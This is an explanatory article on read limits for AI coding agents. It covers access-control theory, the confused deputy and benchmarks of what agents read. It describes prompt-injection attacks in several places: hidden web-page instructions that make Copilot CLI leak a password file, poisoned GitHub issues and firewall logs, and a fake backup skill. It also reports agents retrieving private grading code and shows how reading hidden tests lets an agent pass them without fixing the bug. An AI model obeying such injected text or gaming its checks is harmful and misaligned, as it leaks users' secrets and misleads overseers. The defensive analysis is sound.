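# Limiting which code and software an AI can read

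## How an AI agent reads code, and what access control is

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer by calling tools, together with the programs those tools start. Programmers use agents to find bugs, write features and run tests, and an agent has to read much of a program to do this work. On an ordinary setup, it can read far more than it needs, because it can open any file its user can, including other projects, code licensed from outside suppliers, configuration and passwords. A read limit is a rule that keeps the contents of an item from reaching the model. Read limits belong to access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which data. Most of the ideas behind read limits date from the 1970s.

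Take a clinic that has its own booking system. Five items sit on the developer's laptop:

- the source folder, which holds the code that the clinic's own programmers wrote;
- the tests, small programs that check whether the source code behaves;
- a library for sending text messages, which the clinic licenses from a supplier on terms that restrict who may see its code;
- a file of production passwords, which open the live patient database;
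- a set of hidden acceptance tests, which the clinic runs on finished work before accepting it, and which lose most of their value once whoever did the work has seen them.

The system has a bug that lets two patients book the same slot on the day the clocks go back. The developer asks an agent to fix it.

### One file read, step by step

The model itself never touches a file. It produces text, and the software around it, the harness, does the rest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At the clinic it would go like this:

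1. The harness sends the model a prompt containing its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the developer's request.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a request to read a file, run a command or use a service. Here it requests a command that prints the file responsible for assigning slots.
3. The harness starts that command as a program on the laptop. The program asks the operating system to open the file, and the operating system checks whether the account behind the request may read it.
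4. The harness appends the file's text to the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, which makes another tool call or writes a closing message to the developer.

The text the model has in front of it is its context. With a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, anything in the context has already left the user's machine, because step 5 is a web request. Codex re-sends the whole conversation with every request, partly for privacy, since the server then doesn't need to store anything between requests. Bolin acknowledges that the total amount of data sent therefore grows quadratically. If the agent opens the password file early in a long task, the passwords go out again with each later request. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, but that version includes an encrypted item meant to preserve the model's understanding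 of what came before, so the replacement may not remove a secret.

Copies are also kept elsewhere. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes every message, tool use and result to a plaintext file on the user's own disk, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. As of May 2026, Anthropic itself kept Claude Code data for 30 days under its standard commercial terms and for five years if consumers let the company train on it. It also offered enterprise customers an option with no retention. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit, but there is no way to undo a read.

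Real tasks repeat the loop many times. In a worked example from Anthropic, an agent told to fix failing tests runs them and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, runs the tests again, and reports success. Fixing the clock bug would probably go much the same way. Opening the files is a read, but running the tests can be one too, because a failing test often prints some of the code or data it was checking. A read route is any way an item's contents can reach the context, and an agent with a command line has many. When the harness refuses a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying other approaches is useful for fixing bugs, but it also means that the agent may soon get around a limit that covers only one of several read routes.

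### The account behind the agent

In step 3, the operating system checks the account the command runs under, which is the developer's. Linux attaches user and group identifiers to every running program and uses them to decide which files the program may open, as the manual page *credentials(7)* explains. A program inherits copies of these identifiers from the program that starts it. The developer starts the harness and the harness starts the command, so the command runs as the developer. Anthropic tells users that Claude can do whatever they can do from the command line. Unless the agent runs in a sandbox (a boundary that the operating system enforces), the operating system treats the agent's read of the password file exactly as it would treat the developer's.

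*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) discusses the "borrowed program", a program that a user runs on their own data but that somebody else wrote. It can do anything its user can do, so the user needs some trust in its supplier. An AI agent is a borrowed program with the added difficulty that its supplier cannot list in advance what it will do. One remedy the paper discusses is confinement, in which the program gets the data but the system stops it from releasing the data to anyone else. The paper describes complete confinement on a shared computer as very difficult, perhaps impossible. Confinement fails at the outset for an agent that uses a hosted model, because the agent works by sending what it reads to the model's provider, so the limit has to be on what the agent can read.

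### Subjects, items and rights

NIST, the US standards institute, defines access control in one of its publications as the decision to permit or deny a subject access to system objects. The subject is whatever makes the request, such as a person or a running program. The object is the item requested. A right is permission to do something with the object, such as read it, write to it or run it.

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, put these into a table, the access matrix. Each subject has a row (Lampson's word is "domain"), each item has a column, and each cell holds a set of rights. If A is the matrix, subject *s* may read item *o* only when "read" is in the cell A[*s*, *o*]. For the clinic, the matrix might look like this:

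| | Source folder | Tests | Licensed library | Production passwords | Hidden acceptance tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | read, write, run | read, write, run | read, run | read, write | read, run |
| Agent on the developer's account | read, write, run | read, write, run | read, run | read, write | read, run |
| Agent with its own row | read, write, run | read, run | run | none | none |

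The agent's first row copies the developer's, though strictly speaking the system stores no such row. Most systems store the matrix by column, so each item has an access control list of who may use it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a popular version with only three entries per item, for the creator, one group and everybody. Ordinary Unix and Linux file permissions follow that pattern, which has no separate entry for a program the creator is running. A system can also store the matrix by row and give each subject a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each name an item and carry the right to use it. With either method, setting a read limit means giving the agent its own row. The bottom row is one plausible version for the clock bug, and another developer might fill it in differently.

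The cells hold rights to read a program's source, run the program, or change it. "Limiting an AI's access to software" could mean withholding any of these rights, and in practice a system can withhold one while granting another. Lampson wanted protection systems to support programs that a customer can call but not read. His example was a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) whose supplier charges by the number of statements compiled. The text-message library in the bottom row is handled the same way.

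The opposite arrangement, in which an agent reads freely but needs permission to change anything, is common. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before editing files or running shell commands, and in plan mode it explores the code without editing the source. It can read the files in the project folder from the start. Controlling changes is sensible if the worry is a damaged project, but it does little to protect the contents of a password file in the same folder. Read limits restrict what the model may see, whatever it may run or change. These rights are not perfectly separable, because a program that the agent may run can print data it has loaded, which lets the agent read that data.

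### Lists, defaults and owners

The agent's row can be an allowlist, which names what the agent may read and blocks everything else, or a denylist, which names what the agent may not read and permits everything else. The two can allow the same access to the clinic's five items, but they differ when a sixth is added. If the developer backs up the password file under a new name, a denylist that names only the original lets the agent read the backup, while an allowlist blocks it.

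Saltzer and Schroeder argue firmly for refusing access by default, a principle they call "fail-safe defaults" and credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Their reason is that mistakes are easier to notice this way. If the developer leaves the source folder off an allowlist, the agent quickly gets stuck and somebody corrects the list. But an agent can fix the bug even when the developer has left the passwords off a denylist, so nothing looks wrong. They add that in a large system, people will always have given some items too little thought, and refusing access to those is safer.

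Access control systems also differ in who can change the rules. Under discretionary access control, the owner of an item decides who may use it, and NIST's entry on *discretionary access control (DAC)* includes the power to change the rules. Under mandatory access control, a central authority decides, and the owner cannot overrule it. NIST's entry on *mandatory access control (MAC)* gives a military example in which the owner of a top-secret document cannot relabel it as secret.

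The operating system treats an agent running on the developer's account as the owner of the developer's files. If the developer can remove a rule from that account, so can the agent, unless something outside the account enforces the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned similarly about borrowed programs. They thought the main reason for rules that users can't change was the need to safely run complicated software from outside suppliers, more than the risk of disobedient employees.

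### Least privilege and complete mediation

Refusal by default is one of eight design principles in the 1975 paper. Two others bear directly on read limits. One is least privilege, which requires every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to investigate after a leak. An agent fixing the clock bug surely needs to read the source folder and probably the tests, but it is hard to see why it would need the production passwords.

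The other is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Covering every access is difficult. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex applies to the command-line tool that Codex supplies, while tools the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own guardrails. A read limit enforced only in that sandbox would leave those other tools unchecked. Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. An agent's context makes this problem worse because it holds the contents themselves. If the developer removes a file from the allowlist at noon, the copy that entered the context at eleven is still there.

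The two men offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and both of these are hard to apply to agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An agent has neither a fixed purpose nor fixed code. Suppose a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code. Within GitLab, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right policy changes again, and by then the context may contain text from strangers.

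They worry that complete mediation will be difficult for agents, which lack the settled layers where older systems do their checking. Rules about clicks and keystrokes are too low-level to express anything useful, and there may be no mechanism to enforce rules about intentions. Enforcement looks easier for files on a disk, because opening a file is a definite event that passes through the operating system. Working out which files a bug fix needs seems harder.

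### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A confused deputy is a program that someone without a certain permission tricks into using its own. In the standard example, from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a compiler overwrote a company's billing records because a user had named the billing file as the place for its debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, where it kept usage statistics. Hardy attributed this to the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. He proposed capabilities, which work like tickets for particular files. The company gives the compiler a ticket for the statistics file and the user gives it one for the output file, so the compiler never has to look up a file by name alone under the wrong authority.

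An agent could easily be tricked in the same way, because it has the developer's rights and reads text written by many different people. Prompt injection is text in something the agent reads that steers it away from its user's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. At the clinic, a comment buried in the licensed library might tell the agent to copy the production passwords into its bug report. The agent can open the password file even though the comment's author cannot.

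Prompt injection works because a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A better interface could fix Hardy's compiler, but David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a comparable fix. He advises designers to put more effort into limiting what the system can do than into keeping malicious text away from the model.

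Banning agents from following any instructions they come across while working would not help much either. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that users often want agents to follow such instructions. An agent asked to summarize one issue may find that it depends on another and read that one too, and a tool's documentation is useful only if it influences the agent. Much of the protection therefore has to come from access control, which can stop an agent from reading the passwords so that it cannot reveal them even if a comment in the library tells it to.

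Deciding how far to take this is harder. David C relays a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent at the clinic that had opened the supplier's library would lose access to everything the supplier may not see, including the source folder the agent is supposed to be fixing.

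## What can go wrong when an AI only reads

An agent that only reads can still leak secrets, pick up hostile instructions, find weaknesses in a program, or learn how to pass a test without doing the work. Some of these harms can happen during an ordinary task, without an attacker. Yet many harnesses let an agent read freely and ask for permission only before it changes something.

### Leaks through the context

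An agent can leak code or passwords without any attacker, just by reading files. Suppose the clinic's agent opens the text-message library to see how it formats times. If the model is hosted, the agent's next request sends the supplier's code to the model's provider. The clinic may already have violated its license if the license forbids showing the code to third parties. The production passwords could reach the provider the same way if the agent searched every file on the laptop for the word "booking" and the password file contained it. Once text is in its context, the agent may also copy it into a code comment, a bug report or a web request.

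An attacker can bring about that last step on purpose. In October 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported a test of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers run from the command line. Heaton (2026) describes the test in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*. The agent was in autopilot mode, in which it carries out steps without asking, and the testers had it read a single web page. The page contained hidden instructions, encoded in a form that got past safety filters, along with what the agent needed to decode them. The agent decoded the instructions and followed them as if they were its own. The contents of `.env.prod`, a file where many projects keep production passwords and keys, reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

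One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused. Copilot CLI can pick the model automatically, and Adversa notes that the user then "does not choose, and does not see" which one is in use. A developer using that setting would not know whether the model would refuse the attack or carry it out half the time. The choice of model would have mattered much less if the agent had been unable to read the password file.

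GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability, saying that the user chose to point the agent at untrusted content. The user did make that choice, but looking things up on unfamiliar pages is a large part of programming. GitHub has also addressed similar exploits in the code editor VS Code. Its *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes several of them and considers a user who asks Copilot about an issue that contains malicious instructions.

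Adversa sells AI security and staged the attack itself, so its test is weak evidence of how often such leaks happen in practice. But in 2025 the researcher Omer Mayraz also found a flaw in Copilot Chat, GitHub's conversational assistant, that allowed "silent exfiltration of secrets and source code from private repos". Underhill (2025), in *CamoLeak*, gives its severity as 9.6 on the standard ten-point scale and notes that GitHub has fixed it. Copilot Chat runs with the user's permissions, so a stranger could use a hidden comment to reach private code they had no right to open.

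An agent may also be able to reach well beyond one laptop. Companies can use a tool called Tailscale to connect Codex Cloud, which runs OpenAI's coding agent on OpenAI's servers, to their private networks. Heaton quotes Tailscale as saying, "By default, Codex could reach nearly everything in your tailnet," meaning the private network that Tailscale creates.

### Hostile text that takes over the agent

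In the Copilot CLI test, the agent leaked the file because it followed an instruction it had read. Microsoft describes how this usually happens with agents that respond automatically to activity on GitHub. A stranger writes an issue or a comment, the system copies that text into the model's prompt, and the harness acts on the model's output. The agent runs on a build server, where it can reach secrets, the project's files and a command line. Most of these systems include filters and standing instructions to keep outside text separate from commands. When those fail, the stranger is directing an agent that has the company's access.

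Orca Security tried this on Copilot, starting with a harmless version. Its researchers wrote an issue with an ordinary request for a dark mode and added a line telling Copilot to talk like a pirate, which it did. They then used text that human readers of the issue would not see to make Copilot leak an access token.

The damage from a takeover depends heavily on what the agent can read. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Noma Security demonstrated in July 2026 and named GitLost. The attacker hid instructions in a public issue. An agent with read access to all of the organization's projects followed them and posted confidential data as a public comment. The attacker needed no credentials. Cross reports no confirmed use of the attack in the real world. An agent that answers public issues seems to have little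 need to read private projects. Without that access, it might still have followed the instructions, but it would have had much less confidential data to post.

Hostile text can arrive in places that nobody thinks of as messages. In an attack called GhostJacking, a firewall blocked malicious traffic and, as it should, recorded it word for word in its log. An agent that later reviewed the log followed the instructions in it. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) reports a 90% success rate against Claude Code in a configuration that the vendor recommends. The company's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) describes a case in which reading one-pixel text on a web page made Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, rewrite its own settings file and start the attacker's tool server. If those settings had contained the agent's read limits, the attacker could presumably have removed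 them too.

There is good evidence on the other side. Willison quotes an evaluation that tested Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode on 72 attack scenarios Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. Willison had predicted a disaster for coding agents in 2026 and would like to be wrong, but wants more independent confirmation. Willison suggests trying a malicious package whose instructions for running its tests include a hostile download.

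The figures of 90% and zero don't necessarily conflict, since the attacks and the setups differed. Zero successes in 720 attempts also can't quite rule out a true success rate of 0.4%, because at that rate 720 independent attempts would all fail about 6% of the time. The attempts were probably not independent, since they came from only 72 scenarios, and this weakens the result further. If the true rate were 0.4%, hostile text that reached a thousand agents would take over about four of them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a guard is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%. They doubt that anyone can build provable defenses on a probabilistic model, and they recommend fixed rules outside it.

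Read limits would not stop every takeover. Christodorescu and colleagues examine 11 real attacks and list least privilege among the broken principles in only four: leaks from Microsoft Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They also blame information flow in nearly all 11, meaning that data reached a place it should not have. Willison uses "lethal trifecta" to describe an agent that has private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. A read limit removes some of the private data, and the obvious addition is to block the agent from sending data out.

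### Source code as a guide to weak points

Source code shows how a program handles each kind of input, including the kinds it handles badly. An attacker who can read the code looks for a place that lacks a check, works out what input would reach it, and sends that input to a running copy of the program. Without the code, the attacker has to try many inputs and watch what happens, which is usually slower.

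Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, describes a bug in a widely used JavaScript package that adds files to archives. Just 512 bytes of bad input can bring down a service that relies on it. The package already treats such input as a warning almost everywhere, but in one place it doesn't. This inconsistency is hard to guess without reading the source, and much easier to find by comparing every place where the same input turns up. A language model can do that tedious comparison, which helps explain why some owners have stopped publishing their source.

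The same reading also helps the owner, as when the clinic's agent notices an unchecked form field while fixing the clock bug. It does harm when the AI is working for somebody else or when its findings leak. OODA Loop's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* lists "zero-day vulnerabilities", weaknesses that have no fix yet, among the things Mayraz's attack could extract. A note about such a weakness may be worth more to an attacker than the code itself, because the attacker doesn't have to search for the flaw.

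If three models find mostly different bugs in the same code, as Smith's title suggests, an attacker using one model may find bugs that the program's owner missed when scanning it with another.

### Code that checks the agent's own work

An agent that can read the hidden tests for its work can pass them without fixing the underlying problem, even if there is no attacker and nothing leaves the machine. Suppose one of the clinic's hidden acceptance tests tries to book two patients into the nine o'clock slot on October 25, 2026, and passes only if the system refuses the second. An agent that has not seen the test has to find out why the clock change causes double bookings, but one that has seen it can add a line that refuses second bookings on that date. The test then passes and the clinic accepts the work, but the double bookings return when the clocks change the following autumn.

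This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. Its goal is to make the tests pass, and the test file shows a shortcut. Reading the ordinary tests carries the same risk, but the agent needs them to do its job.

Agents sometimes go looking for such code. In July 2026, OpenAI agents retrieved private grading code from the company's systems, according to an OpenAI account that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). However, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that the agents' activity did not ultimately affect the records under evaluation.

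### Why a read is harder to put right than a write

If the agent damages a source file, the developer can see the change and restore the earlier version, but a read leaves the file unchanged. Even if the harness records the read in a transcript, somebody has to open it and recognize the problem, and people use autopilot modes so that they don't have to watch. In the Copilot CLI test, even a developer watching the screen would have seen nothing wrong.

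No one can take back a leaked copy either. The owner can at best make it worthless, and how well that works depends on what leaked. If the clinic knows about the leak, it can change its production passwords within the hour. Writing new acceptance tests takes longer. The clinic can do very little about the supplier's library, because the code stays just as valuable to whoever has the copy.

Deleting a secret from a project may not remove it from the agent's reach either, since version control systems such as Git keep old versions of files. Abbi Labs' *Breakdown* describes a case that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on December 5, 2026. Unit 42 found 531 websites serving the same short file to coding agents. The file was disguised as a backup skill, included sensible-sounding safety advice, and told agents to copy every branch of a project to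 an unfamiliar server. That would hand over the project's whole history, including any password that a developer had saved by mistake and deleted years ago. A user who glanced at the agent's activity might well mistake the copying for a routine backup. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent followed the instructions.

### The case for letting agents read widely

Giving the agent only the file that contains the bug can also cause errors, because code depends on other code. Suppose the clinic's agent fixes the clock bug by storing appointments in universal time, which has no clock changes. The fix works within the booking system, but the text-message library expects local time, and the agent cannot read the library. In a country whose clocks go forward in spring, patients might get reminders for the wrong hour all summer.

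An agent that cannot see what a function depends on has to guess, and its guesses often look like competent code. This is why coding assistants automatically gather material from across a project, including how it uses outside libraries. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that when a system wrongly refuses access, the mistake is soon noticed. That argument is weaker here, because an agent missing only one helper file may carry on and produce code that runs but is wrong.

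Limiting what an agent can read can also make software less secure. The flaw in Smith's archive package is noticeable only when compared with all the places where the package handles the same input correctly. An agent that can read only the faulty file might have no reason to suspect a problem.

Christodorescu and colleagues accept that an agent does better work with wider access, and that least privilege restricts that access. Changing the limits securely between tasks also requires clearing the agent's context first, so the agent loses what it has learned about the project.

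Better models would strengthen the case for letting an agent read widely. If the result of zero in 720 holds up against new kinds of attack, hostile text becomes less dangerous, which weakens one of the main reasons for keeping files away from the agent. But better models would not help when a license forbids sending code to a provider, or when the agent has already seen a hidden test.

Some limits also hinder the work much more than others. Withholding the production passwords from the agent has almost no effect, because no line of the repair depends on what they are. Much the same is true of the hidden acceptance tests. The library is a harder case, though a page of documentation on its required time format would have prevented the faulty reminders. The agent may turn out to need any file the clinic withholds from the source folder.

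## Choosing which items the AI may read

The clinic cannot know in advance every file its agent will need, but someone has to fill in the agent's row of the access matrix before any software can enforce it. That person must decide how to describe the permitted items and how many to permit.

### Path, repository, label, role or task

The most direct way to describe an item is by its path, the location of a file or folder on disk. The clinic could permit one file, such as the one that assigns slots, or a folder and everything beneath it. Software can check a path quickly and without judgment. But a path doesn't show what a file contains, so if a programmer pastes a password into a permitted source file, the agent can read the password.

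A repository, which holds a project's files and their saved history, is a much coarser unit. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older kind of access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository its user can open. To summarize one repository's open issues, it needs only two read-only tools. A newer kind of token can restrict it to that repository. But rules about repositories can't separate the clinic's hidden acceptance tests from its source code if both are in the same repository.

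Labels describe what an item is, wherever it is stored. The clinic might label files "supplier confidential" or "patient data" and block the agent from reading any file with either label. This works only if somebody labels the files correctly. The agent can still read an unlabeled copy of the password file unless the system also blocks unlabeled files.

A role is a bundle of permissions for a kind of job. GitHub's roles, from least to most access, are Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. A "developer" role would give the clinic's agent whatever a developer needs over a year, far more than one bug fix requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) says roles are popular because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that a program can process, so a system can work out the permissions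 when it assigns the work.

Task-specific permissions can be very narrow. In an example from *Lingering Authority* (2026), an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file into another. It gets the first file and its test at the start, and the second file only when it reaches that step. It never gets a plausible-looking but irrelevant note about packaging.

People describe their tasks loosely, which makes it difficult to choose what the AI may read. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, studied the automatic checkers in three coding agents, which approve or block actions in place of the user. Of 143 actions that went beyond the task, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of any tool. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying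 whose. When one added statement named the permitted environment, owner and component, the checkers approved 8–26% of overreaching actions, down from 67–92%. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

These actions were operations such as deletions and restarts, not reads. The statements also came from the benchmark's answer key, so an ordinary user might not write such good ones. But the form would suit a read limit. For example, "Files in the booking component, written by our own staff, outside production" is short and also covers matching files created later.

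### An item nobody thought of

A denylist lets the agent read any item that nobody thought to list, such as the backup of the password file, while an allowlist blocks it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that coding agents usually start with everything permitted. A denylist added to that access has to grow with every new kind of secret.

An allowlist differs less from a denylist when it names whole folders. Suppose a developer temporarily saves an export of patient records in the source folder. If the allowlist includes that folder, the agent can read the export too, so within the folder the allowlist works like an empty denylist. An allowlist of individual files would block the export, but it would also block a test that a colleague had just added, and perhaps a file that the agent itself had just created.

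A reasonable compromise is to let the AI read the source folder, block known kinds of secrets within it, and keep highly sensitive files elsewhere. Moving a password file out of the project is more reliable than writing a rule to block it.

### Measuring excess and shortfall

Two fractions describe how well a permitted set fits a task:

- Excess = files granted but not needed ÷ files granted.
- Shortfall = files needed but not granted ÷ files needed.

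Suppose the agent on the developer's account can read 12,000 files, and fixing the clock bug requires 40 of them. Excess is 11,960 ÷ 12,000, or 99.7%, and shortfall is zero. The clinic then writes an allowlist of 60 files that includes all 40. Excess falls to 20 ÷ 60, or 33%, and shortfall stays at zero. The table shows the agent's row of the access matrix as a column, with invented file counts.

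| Item | Agent's rights under the allowlist | Readable before | Needed | On the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source folder | read and write listed files, run all | 900 | 30 | 44 |
| Tests | read listed files, run all | 300 | 9 | 15 |
| Licensed library | run, and read one page of documentation | 649 | 1 | 1 |
| Production passwords | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden acceptance tests | none | 50 | 0 | 0 |
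| Everything else on the laptop | run only | 10,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 12,000 | 40 | 60 |

The starting figure of 99.7% is plausible. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

Either fraction alone is easy to game, since granting everything brings shortfall to zero and granting only one needed file brings excess to zero. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Ajar* about a related pair of scores for defenses, meaning software that decides whether an agent's tool call may run. They tested five defenses on a mixture of calls that a task needed and calls that it didn't. Two of the defenses left almost the same amount of unneeded access open, but the slightly tighter one completed 37 percentage points more of the tasks, so a tighter defense evidently doesn't have to make the agent less useful.

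Counting files also treats them all as equal. If the clinic swapped one of the 20 spare files for the production passwords, excess would still be 33%. Sharma and colleagues instead weight each unneeded call by its harm, from 1 to 27. But their scale depends partly on whether an action can be undone, and it puts reads in the lowest tier. That makes sense for an agent that can transfer money but is wrong for a read limit, because nobody can undo a read, and the clinic would want to weight its password file very heavily.

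Shortfall has a similar problem. If the developer drops two needed helper files from the list, shortfall is only 5%, but the agent may produce a repair that doesn't work. Neither fraction includes the time people spend correcting the list. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria.

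### What agents read when nothing stops them

Both fractions depend on knowing which files a task needs. *ContextBench* (2026) tried to identify these files for 1,136 real bug reports and similar issues. Expert developers started from the correct fix and traced the code it depended on. The researchers then checked whether a model such as GPT-5 could solve the issue from that code alone, and a different annotator removed anything redundant. This left 4,548 files, about four per task.

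Agents read much less precisely. On a subset of 500 tasks, an agent called OpenHands, running GPT-5, missed 27% of the needed files on average (the shortfall), and 60% of the files it opened were not needed (the excess). Both measures here count files opened rather than files granted. For mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler agent with the same model, the shortfall was 32% and the excess was 29%. OpenHands solved 49% of the tasks and mini-SWE-agent solved 47%, so the extra reading helped OpenHands very little. GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, which may read differently.

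The count of four files per task was also made with hindsight. A programmer hunting the clock bug might need to open the calendar code to rule it out, even though the repair doesn't involve that file. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), a similar benchmark, warns that counting unlabeled files as waste may penalize useful ones. Making an allowlist with no spare files would require knowing the answer before starting, so the clinic's 20 are probably reasonable.

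*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, reports reading failures for four agents. Smolagents, OpenHands and Agno each ran with three models, and Claude Code ran with one. The tasks were writing a missing function, deleting or moving code and files, and running or testing a function. The table gives the percentage of runs with a reading failure.

| Agent | Model | Writing code | Managing files | Running or testing |
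|---|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | GPT-5 | 21.7 | 41.5 | 51.0 |
| smolagents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| smolagents | Qwen-Coder-30B | 32.8 | 48.5 | 90.0 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 23.3 | 39.0 | 61.5 |
| OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3 | 49.0 | 97.5 |
| OpenHands | Qwen-Coder-30B | 23.5 | 55.5 | 74.0 |
| Agno | GPT-5 | 27.0 | 51.0 | 97.5 |
| Agno | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.2 | 67.5 | 98.5 |
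| Agno | Qwen-Coder-30B | 25.5 | 50.5 | 95.5 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.0 | 18.5 | 73.5 |

These numbers are hard to use for setting a read limit because the measure counts reading too little and reading too much as the same failure. A run passes only if the agent opens every file on a predefined list and no others. At the clinic, an agent that missed one of the 40 needed files would fail, and so would an agent that read all 40 and then the production passwords. The clinic should let the first agent read more files and the second fewer.

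Based on inspecting runs by hand, Do and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to agents acting before they have read enough. That may well be right, but it can't be established from the failure rates alone. Claude Code failed the reading measure in 73.5% of the running and testing tasks but failed to do what the user asked in only 0.5%, so it either read extra files or succeeded without some that the benchmark counts as necessary. Agno's very high rates may simply reflect failure at the tasks themselves, since with GPT-5 it failed 98% of them outright.

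The scoring seems sound. A model judged each run and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96.5% of a sample of 200.

Do and colleagues also tried to improve how the agents read, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Written rules about inspecting the relevant files reduced failures from 52% to 39% for smolagents, but only from 60% to 56% for OpenHands. Combining the rules with special tools, some of which trace the files a piece of code depends on, reduced failures to 21% and 44%. Similar tracing could be used to draft an allowlist, starting from the file that assigns slots and adding whatever it imports. However, the import-tracing tool listed only direct imports, and agents sometimes treated its output as complete. An allowlist drafted the same way would omit any files that the imported files themselves import.

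### Why fixed lists cannot state most rules

Many projects already write down rules for their agents in instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, which the harness gives to the model. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files of 64 popular public projects as of May 23, 2026. Of the 2,116 statements they extracted, 1,361 were policies, which require, forbid or set a condition on something the agent does, and the rest were descriptions. A computer system could observe compliance with 1,127 of the policies. The others concerned matters such as how the agent should explain its reasoning.

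Only 26.4% of those 1,127 policies were self-contained, meaning that the text named every command and path needed to apply the policy. One example is "Never push to main directly." Another 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project. For example, no program can enforce "Never modify upstream source code" until somebody identifies the folders that hold upstream code. The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, as in "Do not update dependencies without approval."

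A fixed list that came with the harness and applied to every project could therefore state only about a quarter of the rules. A list written for one project can state more, because a developer who knows the clinic's code can replace "upstream source" with a path in a minute, and the path stays correct until someone moves the folder. The rules that depend on the task still can't be written until the task is known.

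Some rules can't be written as a list of items. For example, "Data read from .env must not reach the network" lets the agent read a file of settings and passwords but restricts what may happen afterward. About 16% of the policies depended in this way on the order of events or the movement of data. The study wasn't limited to rules about reading, and a model did most of the sorting while people checked a sample of 100 statements. Zheng and colleagues propose that the agent turn such rules into concrete ones, which the operating system then enforces.

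It is doubtful that agents can be trusted to draft their own permissions. Yan, Weng and colleagues (*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, 2026) gave models 120 tasks and asked them to write a policy for each, listing the files the agent could read, write or run. Leading models often left out files that the task required while also granting access to sensitive ones that it didn't. More reasoning did not help, and only made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake.

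Splitting the job into two steps helped. The model first went through the task and listed everything it might access, then questioned each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it made attacks less successful for every model tested.

### Permission-minimality testing

Instead of predicting what a task needs, one can take a permission away and see whether the agent still succeeds. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, call this permission-minimality testing. They built it to catch malicious instruction files, which ask for access that the work doesn't require. It works as follows:

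1. A model translates the instructions into separate permissions, such as reading one file or connecting to one server.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox that allows all of them, and functional tests check the result.
3. Aletheia restores the project to its original state, removes one permission and runs the agent again with the same instructions.
4. If both results pass the tests, and the removal really reduced what the agent could reach, the permission was unnecessary for that task.
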